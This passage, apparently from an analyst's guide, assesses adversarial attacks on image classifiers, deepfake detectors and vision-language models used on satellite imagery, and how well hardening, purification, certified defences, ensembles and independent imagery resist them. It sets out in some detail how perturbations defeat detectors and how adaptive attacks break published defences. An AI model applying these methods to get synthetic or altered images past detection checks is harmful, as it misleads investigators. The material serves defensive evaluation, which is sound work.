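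Many leading deepfake detectors depend on people being visible, according to several teams of forensic experts who analysed a manipulated video of the 2025 bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. The experts belong to a group run by the human rights organisation WITNESS that examines suspected deepfakes. The detection industry developed around fake faces, anlen and Wojciak explain, so its training data and tests concentrate on features such as skin texture and blinking. The same warning came up with videos of an explosion in Iran and a protest in Georgia. Real footage with synthetic smoke or explosions added was a particular problem.

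This finding comes from a handful of video investigations, so it does not establish how well detectors work on still images of buildings or on satellite images. The poor results on RSFAKE-1M are consistent with it, but there is contrary evidence. A version of AIDE trained on everyday pictures scored 50% on RSFAKE-1M but 73 to 83% on the tests by Arndt and colleagues. An unsuitable detector can evidently look useless or fairly good depending on the images it is tested on, so a buyer should ask for a test on images like their own.

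### Attacks on the detectors

A detector of synthetic images is a neural network that computes a score, so the gradient methods described earlier work on it too. Researchers usually measure the effect with the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen synthetic image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. In 2020, Carlini and Farid reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with full access to the model and to 0.22 without it.

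Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested whether newer detectors do better. With full access to the detector and a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps of PGD removed at least 94% of the AUROC for all seven detectors they attacked.

Perturbations computed on a single detector transferred mainly to detectors of similar design. Those computed on detectors that use the image-and-text model CLIP reduced the AUROC of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 78%, but reduced that of two detectors of a different type by at most 5.5%. Attacking six detectors at once largely overcame this limit and reduced the AUROC of the seventh by 55 to 98%. Random noise was far less effective, so general damage to the image does not explain the result.

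For the published collection, Eddoubi and colleagues computed perturbations on all seven detectors together, then tested them on five detectors that other researchers had trained independently. Three of the five lost 20 to 25% of their AUROC. The other two fell from 0.93 to 0.34 and from 0.78 to 0.15. In a separate example, a commercial detector classified a false news picture from 2023 as synthetic with 70% confidence. After the researchers altered the picture, the detector classified it as real with 91% confidence.

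These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. Eddoubi and colleagues saved the images without lossy compression, which could have weakened the perturbations, and they do not claim that changes of this size are invisible. They also perturbed the real images to make them look synthetic, which lowers the AUROC further, but a forger who posts one false picture can alter only that picture.

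Altering real images is also a threat. Someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph of a bombed school by circulating a perturbed copy that detectors mark as synthetic. An investigator who had only that copy might reject real evidence. The AUROC combines errors of this kind with those in which synthetic images pass as real, so it does not show which kind is easier to cause.

RAID contains everyday pictures, so its results may not carry over exactly to detectors trained on satellite images. If a social network recompresses an image, that could remove part of a perturbation, but it would also remove some of the generator's traces, so the forger might still benefit.

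### How much an alarm is worth

If synthetic images are rare, most of a good detector's alarms will be false, even if nobody tries to fool it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images an analyst receives are synthetic, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It will flag 95 synthetic images and 495 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
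| Real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged images, or about 16%, are synthetic. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of real and synthetic images, 95% of the flagged images would be synthetic. If p is the share of images that are synthetic, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of flagged images that are synthetic = p · c / ( p · c + (1 − p) · f )

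Catching every synthetic image would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 16% to 17%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. The jump in false alarms on unfamiliar real images therefore matters a great deal. If 1% of images were synthetic, and AIDE performed at the rates Arndt and colleagues measured on new generators, 29% of its alarms would be correct when the real images came from known collections, but only 4% when they came from new collections.

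The source of the pictures matters just as much. Far fewer than 1% of files that come directly from a satellite operator may be synthetic, in which case almost every alarm would be false. Among pictures posted anonymously after an air strike, the share might be 20%, and then 83% of the alarms in the original example would be correct. An analyst therefore needs a rough estimate of how common fakes are in each source before deciding how to respond to an alarm.

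In the original example, passing the detector is fairly good evidence that an image is real, because only about 1 in 1,900 unflagged images is synthetic, compared with 1 in 100 of all the images tested. But if forgers perturbed their images and the detector caught only 20% of them, about 1 in 120 unflagged images would be synthetic, so passing would be almost no evidence that an image is real.

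## Does hardening the model help?

Hardening helps against small changes to an image. On a standard test with everyday photographs, training on attacked images has raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 60%. Programs that clean an image before it reaches the model have reportedly achieved similar gains on satellite images, but they have been tested only against attackers who did not account for the cleaning. A few defences are mathematically proven to work, but only within narrow limits.

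### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard attack, wrote this as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

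Here δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over all training images x and their right answers y. The maximisation attacks the current model, and the minimisation trains it on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD on each image.

In the first worked example, the worst perturbation within 2/255 shifted the linear building detector's score by ε · m · n, or 0.77, enough to turn a score of 0.5 negative. Adversarial training penalises this shift, which reduces the average weight size m. If m fell from 0.0005 to 0.0002 and the building still scored 0.5, the shift would be only 0.31, and the detector would still detect the building. To keep that score with smaller weights, however, the detector has to rely on pixels that differ strongly between buildings and other scenes. It gives up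 many weak clues that help on ordinary images, so it may be less accurate on them.

Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. A single-step attack takes less but tends to give a weaker model.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) points out that a model can end up resisting only the kind of attack used in its training. Researchers therefore usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

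### Sixty per cent, at a budget of 4/255

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks hardened models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. ImageNet contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Model | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0% |
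| ImageNet, 4/255 | hardened ResNet-50, 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best hardened model (Swin-L) | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary WideResNet | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best hardened model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best hardened model | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The best ImageNet model, Swin-L, is a much larger network than ResNet-50, which may be why it appears to have gained robustness without losing accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 hardened ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design. On unaltered images, the hardened models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate, with results ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 14 points for the ten models with an exact counterpart. Some of the ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe although a better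 one exists, so the true loss may be larger.

Bunzel notes in July 2026 that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures are less current than they look. Several of the top models are also closely related. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models of February 2025 and excluded seven because they were two models it already used, smaller variants of those two, or models built on them. Small differences near the top mean little. Bunzel lists one model at 62.1% accuracy under attack, while RobustBench's table lists it at 58.9%, possibly because somebody found a stronger attack.

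The attack's budget, which limits how much it can change each pixel, matters more to an analyst than the ranking. Bai and colleagues and the GeoThreat attack both used 16/255 on overhead images, four times the ImageNet budget here, and a patch has no such limit, so good results at 4/255 don't show that a model will withstand either kind of attack.

Hardening can also make a model worse at handling weather. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 74% of 1,000 pictures correctly in the heaviest simulated fog, while three hardened models got 22 to 39% right. Hardening helped on average across all kinds of natural disturbance, but people who work with hazy satellite images should test a hardened model on haze before adopting it.

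### Hardening the encoder of a vision-language model

Many vision-language models take their image encoder from CLIP, so a developer can harden the encoder without changing the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in *Robust CLIP* (2024) by training the encoder to keep its output for a perturbed image close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered image. The training needs no labels, and the hardened encoder can replace the original in a finished model without further training.

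This is a promising defence against GeoThreat, which moves an encoder's output towards that of another scene. But Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoders against perturbations of only up to 2/255 and 4/255, far smaller than GeoThreat's. None of the vision-language models in the GeoThreat test had a hardened encoder, so the test doesn't show how much one would help.

### Cleaning the image first

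Purification leaves the model as it is and tries to remove the perturbation from the image. An operator can therefore add it to software that they cannot retrain. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, developed such a defence, UAD-RS, for overhead images. It first adds random noise to the attacked image x′:

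x″ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise, and a lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise level rises. With a = 0.97 and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 22 levels out of 255, several times the size of a typical perturbation, so it masks the perturbation. A diffusion model trained on unaltered images then removes the noise step by step and fills in what such images normally contain. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation without destroying small buildings.

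In *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, Sun, Fu and colleagues defend software that marks the objects that stand out in an overhead image. Their attack edits the image file to add a synthetic cloud, using gradient steps to adjust the cloud's density and the image's brightness so that the result misleads the software but looks like ordinary cloud. The defence, DefenseNet, is a network trained to turn these cloudy images back into clear ones.

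| Task and attack | Before the attack | Under attack | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification, white-box (CW) | 96.4% | 0% | 66.9% |
| Scene classification, transferred (Mixup) | 96.4% | 3.6% | 49.0% |
| Land-cover labelling, white-box (CW) | 83.6% | 59.2% | 77.8% |
| Standout objects, computed cloud | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Standout objects, attack new to DefenseNet (VMIFGSM) | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

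The first three rows are for UAD-RS and give the share of images or pixels labelled correctly. The last two are for DefenseNet and give an F-score from 0 to 1. Their starting score is for images with ordinary cloud. The score without cloud was 0.90.

UAD-RS recovered a great deal of accuracy, but a classifier that still mislabels a third or half of the attacked images is a poor tool. In a few tests, UAD-RS slightly lowered accuracy. On satellite images of Zurich, for example, one network's accuracy under the Mixup attack fell from 54.9% to 53.1% after cleaning. An older purification method did better than UAD-RS against five of the seven attacks on one classifier, by up to 14 points, so the claim that UAD-RS consistently outperforms other methods is too strong.

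The diffusion model also works better when it has been trained on the kind of image it cleans. On a second collection, a diffusion model trained on that collection restored accuracy under the CW attack to 57.3%, while one trained on the first collection restored it to only 38.6%. An analyst whose images come from a sensor not represented in the training data is likely to see this kind of loss.

UAD-RS chooses its noise level by trying twelve settings on 100 images altered by the same attack and keeping the best, although Yu and colleagues state that it needs no information about the attack. An analyst who receives one altered image among thousands of ordinary ones has no such sample. The published results also cover only attacked images, so they do not show how many correct answers the cleaning would make wrong on unaltered images.

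DefenseNet almost fully reversed the attack it was trained on and did much worse against some others. Sun and colleagues call the first case "white-box", meaning only that the defence saw the attack in training. A second version of the network raised the score in the last row to 0.53 and did not lower the score on images with ordinary cloud, which the first version had reduced from 0.83 to 0.77. JPEG compression alone raised the score under the cloud attack from 0.26 to 0.62, so that attack is rather fragile.

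### Tests that ignore the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows everything about the defence and designs the attack after the defence is complete. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives this definition and says that testing against such attacks is a necessary part of proposing any defence.

It also recommends counting an image as safe only if the classifier gets it right under every attack tried. Suppose two attacks each mislead a classifier on half of the images, but on different halves. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 0% if the attacker can choose between them for each image.

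A defence can look stronger than it is if it disrupts the gradient that attacks such as PGD rely on. If the defence flattens or scrambles the gradient, or adds random noise to it, PGD fails to find a damaging perturbation, although one may lie close to the original image. An attacker who knows the cause can often work around it, for example by replacing the disruptive component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

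By 2020, most designers of defences included adaptive attacks in their tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. Their attacks at least partly defeated all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of a model without the defence. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

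One of the thirteen, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, which destroys the gradient. Another, ME-Net, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, which is a form of purification. Two others combine several models.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole defence where they could, or found the one or two components it depended on. They also replaced loss functions that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. No single method worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test. They claim that the evidence for the ideas behind the defences was inadequate, not that the ideas are worthless.

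A late-2020 ranking in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* shows how much accuracy some defences kept under attack. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, k-Winners Take All kept 18.5%. Another of the thirteen defences kept 43.5%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, published years earlier. Four other published defences kept less than 1.4%.

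### The satellite defences by the same standard

Neither UAD-RS nor DefenseNet has passed such a test. Yu and colleagues computed their white-box attacks on the classifier alone and cleaned the images afterwards, so the 66.9% is the accuracy against an attacker who does not know about the cleaning. An attacker who picked the most damaging of the seven existing attacks for each image would reduce accuracy to at most 49.0%. UAD-RS also adds random noise. RobustBench excludes defences with random steps unless they come with a proof of robustness, because such steps often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust.

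DefenseNet would be easier to test. It is an ordinary network placed in front of another, so an attacker with full access could treat the two as one network and run PGD on it. Sun and colleagues did not try this attack. It would probably lower the 0.82 considerably, though the size of the drop is unknown.

The published figures still have some value. An outsider who reuses a perturbation computed for another system may not know about the cleaning step, in which case the recovery could be close to what the studies report. A buyer should treat that as protection against careless attackers and ask who has since tried to defeat the defence.

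### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, however clever, can change the model's output for a given image. How much protection it gives depends on that limit and on the share of images the proof covers.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the copies, the answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's total size stays below

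R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noise has standard deviation σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, R is 0.5. For changes up to that size, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the right answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures, with 67% accuracy on unaltered ones. Even changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by one level out of 255 gives a total size of 1.5, three times the limit.

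Patches need a different proof, because they change a small area without restraint. PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues (2022), works with any image classifier. Suppose that the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the patch is at most 32 by 32, about 2% of the area:

1. The program makes 36 copies of the image and covers a different 64-by-64 square in each. It spaces the squares so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is.
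2. The classifier labels all the copies. If the labels agree, the program returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the program takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second square in each of the 36 positions. If the minority label survives every second square, the program returns it.
4. If no minority label survives, the program returns the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the unattacked image correctly under every pair of squares. The copy that hides the patch will then get the right label. If that label is in the minority, it passes the second round because the patch is already hidden. A wrong minority label is rejected, because one of the second squares will hide the patch and the classifier will then give the right label. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures and guaranteed the right label for 62.1% of them against one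 square patch covering 2% of the image.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defences in computer vision* (2021) describes Shadow Attack as breaking certified defences. The attack makes natural-looking changes that are larger than the limit allows, so that the defence certifies a wrong answer, but it does not refute any proof. An analyst who sees a certificate therefore still doesn't know whether the image is authentic.

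The guarantee works poorly for satellite scenes. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the 32-pixel patch in the example is almost 10 metres wide, which is wide enough for a pattern on a vehicle. But the squares that hide the patch are 19 metres wide, so one of them would cover a whole truck. The classifier then couldn't detect the truck even in an unattacked image, so the proof's condition fails. The guarantee is better suited to labelling a whole tile "industrial", since most of the buildings remain visible.

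A scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels contains about 2,000 such tiles, and each needs at least 36 predictions instead of one. The proof in this form also covers only one patch per tile, and whoever runs the compound could lay out two.

Object detectors return many boxes, so the masked copies of an image have no single label to compare. ObjectSeeker, a later method from the same research group, adapts the masking idea to detectors and offers a guarantee against patches that hide objects. The guarantee does not cover patches that create false boxes, so an empty yard could still appear to contain a building.

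## Do ensembles and independent cross-checks catch what one model misses?

Ensembles and independent cross-checks catch some of what one model misses. Models that process the same file often share weaknesses, and researchers have defeated published ensembles by computing one perturbation against all the members at once. A second image from a separate source is a much stronger check and has exposed several fakes, but only where somebody had taken such an image and was willing to release it.

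### Four ways to combine models

An ensemble runs several models and combines or compares their outputs before accepting a result. Averaging compares the models' mean score with a threshold, while voting accepts the answer that most models give. A stricter rule requires agreement, for example by reporting a building only if every model does. An ensemble can also send any image on which the models disagree to a person.

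Suppose three models look for buildings in small image tiles. Each misses 10% of the buildings and reports a building in 5% of the empty tiles, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Buildings missed | Empty tiles reported as buildings |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 10% | 5% |
| Report if any model does | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Report if at least two do | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Report only if all three do | 27.1% | 0.01% |
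| Ask a person if the models disagree | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring the models to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost triples the misses, which helps an attacker who wants to hide something. Accepting a report from any model reduces misses but increases false alarms. The last row looks best because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake and has time to look at 27% of the tiles with buildings and 14% of the empty ones.

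Averaging is not in the table because its error rates depend on the models' scores. If the threshold is 0.5 and three models give scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, two vote for a building, but the average is 0.42. An attacker who can greatly lower one model's score may therefore defeat an average without fooling the other two.

### When the models share a weakness

Suppose an attacker tries to hide a building from three models, and each attempt has a 30% chance of fooling each model. If the models fail independently, an attempt fools all three with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. But suppose instead that 20% of attempts fool all three by exploiting a shared weakness, and the other 80% fool each model independently 12.5% of the time. Each model still fails 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of the time, but all three fail together 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2% of the time.

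| Share of attempts that fool | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| all three models | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| at least two | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| one or two, so that they disagree | 63.0% | 26.3% |
| none | 34.3% | 53.6% |

Voting helps only modestly, whether the models fail independently or share a weakness. Independent models are useful mainly because disagreement between them signals a possible error. A shared weakness removes much of that benefit, and adding models doesn't restore it. Ten independent models would all fail together about 0.0006% of the time, but ten models with the shared weakness would still do so at least 20% of the time. Testing each model separately can't distinguish the two cases, because each model's failure rate is 30% in both.

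Real models make many of the same errors even when nobody attacks them. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 vision-language models on questions about pictures. The models came from eight families, whose members share architecture and training methods. The correlations between their errors imply that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On the main set of questions, a vote weighted by each model's accuracy was right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the best single model. On another set, the vote did slightly worse than the best model.

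Errors had a correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families, so mixing families removes only part of the overlap. Some of the overlap may come from questions that are hard for any model. Giving each family a single vote corrected about a quarter of the answers where the majority had outvoted the best model, but it lost roughly as many correct answers on easier questions.

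These errors occurred naturally, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the models fail together. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure such shared failures by counting how many different attacks are needed to fool a given share of a group of models. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, groups with varied designs and training needed more attacks than groups that differed only in their random starting values. When the researchers trained 20 varied classifiers on labels from a single teacher model, the number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the group fell substantially, although attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before.

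The counts are upper limits because the search may miss a single perturbation that fools more models. Even so, an analyst who buys building detectors from three companies should ask whether the companies trained them on the same labels or started from the same downloaded network.

### Attacking every member at once

An attacker who knows every model in an ensemble can attack them all at once by taking gradient steps on the sum of their losses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used attacks of this kind on three combined defences, including feature squeezing and an ensemble of specialists. Feature squeezing gives one classifier the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The specialist ensemble combines a general classifier with others that each distinguish only some of the classes. The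 attacks defeated both of these defences on every image tested.

The third combined three separately developed detectors of perturbed images and flagged an image if any of them did. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the total size of the perturbation needed for a successful attack rose 60%, from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. The larger perturbation still changed a typical pixel value by less than one level out of 255.

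Perturbations computed against either of the first two detectors fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third added little protection. Perturbations computed against the third fooled the others only 18 to 21% of the time. How well an ensemble protects against an attack can therefore depend on which detector the attacker computes perturbations against.

Earlier work had shown that each of these detectors was weak alone, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from combining strong defences. The experiment may also have overestimated how much an attacker must alter an image. On CIFAR-10, fooling the complete feature-squeezing check took a smaller perturbation than fooling its colour reduction alone, probably because the search for small perturbations that fool colour reduction was not very good.

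*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed an ensemble inside a single network. The method makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches classifiers to several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores and limits the influence of any one that is very confident. The claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72% under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

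In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images from each of two collections. Each of the last three rows adds one technique to the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-100, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
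| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax had hidden the gradient from the attack. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a usable gradient, and the resulting perturbations also worked on the original defence. None of these techniques was new. The evaluation did not cover the larger models behind the 72% claim, because their designers had not released them. The first version of the evaluation contained a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. One of the defence's designers found it, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

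*ATHENA* (2020) argued for using many weak classifiers that each see a differently transformed copy of the image and then vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks on this type of ensemble and concluded that the ensembles do not provide the expected robustness.

### Training models to fail differently

More recent work tries to make an ensemble's members fail on different perturbations. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several image filters so that their gradients point in different directions. Perturbations of up to 4/255 computed against one filter rarely worked against another. *Learning from Peers* (2025) has the members learn from one another and reports that perturbations transfer between them less than they do with competing training methods. Low transfer protects against an attacker who knows only one member, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble withstands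 a perturbation computed against all of them.

Hardening the individual models in an ensemble can make them more likely to fail together. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how strongly each model reacts to small changes made the models individually harder to fool but also more alike, so perturbations transferred more easily between them. It proposes a training method, LOTOS, to counter this effect. *CEAR* (2026) adds mathematical guarantees to an ensemble and finds that combining the outputs with a type of median gave better results when the models were confident and the perturbations small, while fixed weights worked better for larger perturbations.

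Attackers can use ensembles too. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) computes patches using several object detectors together. Three detectors produced a stronger attack than two but required much more computing, so the final method uses two. An ensemble therefore increases the computing an attacker needs, but only once for each printed patch. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), the strongest perturbations computed on several models fooled seven defended classifiers 86% of the time on average.

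Yu and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one change detection model transferred weakly to others, which suggests that different models would often disagree about images altered this way. They did not test perturbations computed on several models at once.

Vision-language models with different names may use nearly the same image encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that perturbations transferred well among models with CLIP-based encoders but poorly between these models and ones with another family of encoders, even though all used the same language model. The other encoders had been through large-scale adversarial training, which may explain their resistance as much as the difference in encoders does. An analyst still gets a better check from a second model with a different encoder than from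 one with the same encoder, but an attack computed on several encoders, as GeoThreat was, could reduce the benefit.

Some defences question one model repeatedly. *PDA* (2026) paraphrases the question and combines the answers. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares a model's responses to transformed copies of the image and uses a powerful language model only when they diverge. This saves computing on ordinary images, but every answer still depends on the same encoder. Malik and colleagues found that random transformations alone raised an unhardened model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models. They warn that an attacker who knows about the transformations could design a perturbation to survive them.

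### Evidence from another sensor

Adding more building detectors will not expose a synthetic picture of a building, because detecting a building in it is the correct result. The analyst needs evidence from a source other than that image file.

Most of the evidence on attacks against several sensors concerns cars. Many self-driving systems combine camera images with data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed a 3D-printed object that such a combined system failed to detect, which challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead both sensors at once. Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, placed a single object on top of cars in a standard driving dataset. The cars went undetected more than half the time, both in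 systems that combine the sensors and in systems that process each one separately. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later attack that used one object against camera, LiDAR and radar together.

An attacker may not need to mislead every sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacks fusion models through the camera alone. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a few dozen false LiDAR points near a real object compromised five fusion models, even though the attacker did not know how the models worked.

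*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that models combining data from two sensors resisted attacks on one sensor better than models that used only that sensor. However, training the combined models against attacks on one sensor often made them more vulnerable to attacks on that sensor, and also weakened them against attacks on the other.

Fusion also gives the attacker a single output to target. *A2RNet* (2024) shows that perturbations can spoil a fused infrared and visible image and the object detection that follows. An analyst with radar and optical images of the compound would therefore do better to analyse them separately and compare the conclusions. If someone has perturbed the optical file, the radar result is unaffected and the analyst can see the conflict.

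It is also harder for an attacker on the ground to fool both radar and optical satellites than to fool a car's two sensors. An object in front of a car faces both sensors at the same moment and from nearly the same place, whereas the satellites usually pass at different times and angles. An aircraft painted on tarmac may look convincing in an optical image, but it lacks the upright metal surfaces that produce strong radar echoes. A careful decoy maker could, however, add radar reflectors.

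### A second image from another source

If three models read the same file, an attacker who alters it changes the input to all three. A second satellite operator has its own satellites, servers and staff, so the attacker would have to break into both systems or persuade both operators to cooperate to keep their images consistent. Someone who posts a synthetic picture online can do neither. Decoys and coverings on the ground appear in any optical satellite's images, so they don't require tampering with either operator's files.

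Cross-checking requires sources that are actually independent. Two map services may buy their pictures from the same operator, and several publications may receive a photograph from the same agency. In 2026, Der Spiegel removed several very likely AI-generated pictures from its Iran coverage, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The pictures had come from the agency SalamPix through another agency. Die Zeit, Stern and other German outlets were also affected, so finding the same picture in all of them would not have confirmed that it was real.

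Whether a second image can expose a fake also depends on its date. Suppose a picture shows a crater in the compound, said to be from a bomb on 10 March. A genuine image of the intact yard from 9 March can't test that claim, while one from 11 March refutes it unless somebody filled the crater overnight. The second image also needs to be analysed separately. In the change detection experiments, altering one image damaged the labels for both dates, so a second image processed with the first in the same model is not an independent check.

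Ground photographs can show the height of a building or the inside of an open shed. But they often arrive through the same channels as fakes, so the analyst must first establish where and when they were taken.

After a militant attack at Niamey airport in Niger, pictures circulated that appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor said its own images helped confirm that the pictures were fake and almost certainly AI-generated, as AFP reported. This is the company's account of its own product, but checking pictures against satellite images is a sound method.

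Yandex Maps showed a forest where a Russian military facility stands near St Petersburg. Strick (2026) reports in *OSINT Field Notes #13* that someone had covered the site with repeated squares of copied trees. The repetition was conspicuous, and images from other providers showed buildings and paved areas there. He points out that a less repetitive edit, perhaps made with generative AI, might have been hard to identify from the image alone. Comparing images from different providers would work just as well on such an edit.

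A second provider may also have altered its images. On the South Korean service Naver Maps, copied forest covered a military area in Seoul. Google Earth blurred the same area, so its image did not show what was there, but an archive from the mapping company Esri showed buildings and roads. Purchased images can be altered too. In 2013, an aerial picture a researcher had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area.

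The forger made the false picture of the radar in Qatar from an image of the base in Bahrain, and Strick notes that separate satellite images showed real damage at that base. An independent image can therefore confirm that an attack happened even when the first picture is worthless as evidence. None of these cases involved image analysis software, and they include only alterations that somebody noticed.

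### When operators withhold images

Independent satellite images of the Middle East were harder to get in March 2026, while fakes about the war there were spreading. The Decoder, citing AFP, reported that Planet Labs had extended its delay on high-resolution images of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases from four days to two weeks. Planet runs the world's largest fleet of Earth observation satellites. Vantor was blocking images of US and allied bases. Both companies told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders.

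The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks of that war. With a two-week delay, a fake satellite picture posted on the day of a strike could circulate for that long before a Planet image was available to refute it. An analyst who relied on both companies would also have lost both checks at some sites, even though the companies are separate.

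Free satellite images from public programmes, such as Europe's Sentinel-2, can fill part of the gap. At 10 metres per pixel, they might show that a large terminal had burned, but not whether a small radar was missing.

### How much a reviewer can catch

Flagging disagreement works only if someone can resolve it. Suppose the three building detectors in the first example process 10,000 tiles, of which 100 contain buildings. They disagree on about 27 of the tiles with buildings and 1,411 of the empty ones. At a minute per tile, a reviewer would need 24 hours to check them all. A reviewer who overlooked 10% of the 27 buildings would miss about three, compared with the 0.1 buildings that all three models miss on average. If a perturbation fooled all three models, they would agree, and the tile would not be flagged for review.

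These reviewer figures are assumptions. Bugaud, like He and colleagues, scored only the software's outputs, so their results don't show how well a person would have judged the difficult cases. The known fakes don't give an error rate for reviewers either. People exposed the Tehran Times picture, but picture editors at several German outlets let the SalamPix images through.

When a faint perturbation hides a building from the software, a reviewer who opens the file can still see it. Closer inspection may not reveal that a good synthetic image is fake, so the reviewer's time is better spent finding a second image.

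## Do provenance checks stop altered and synthetic images?

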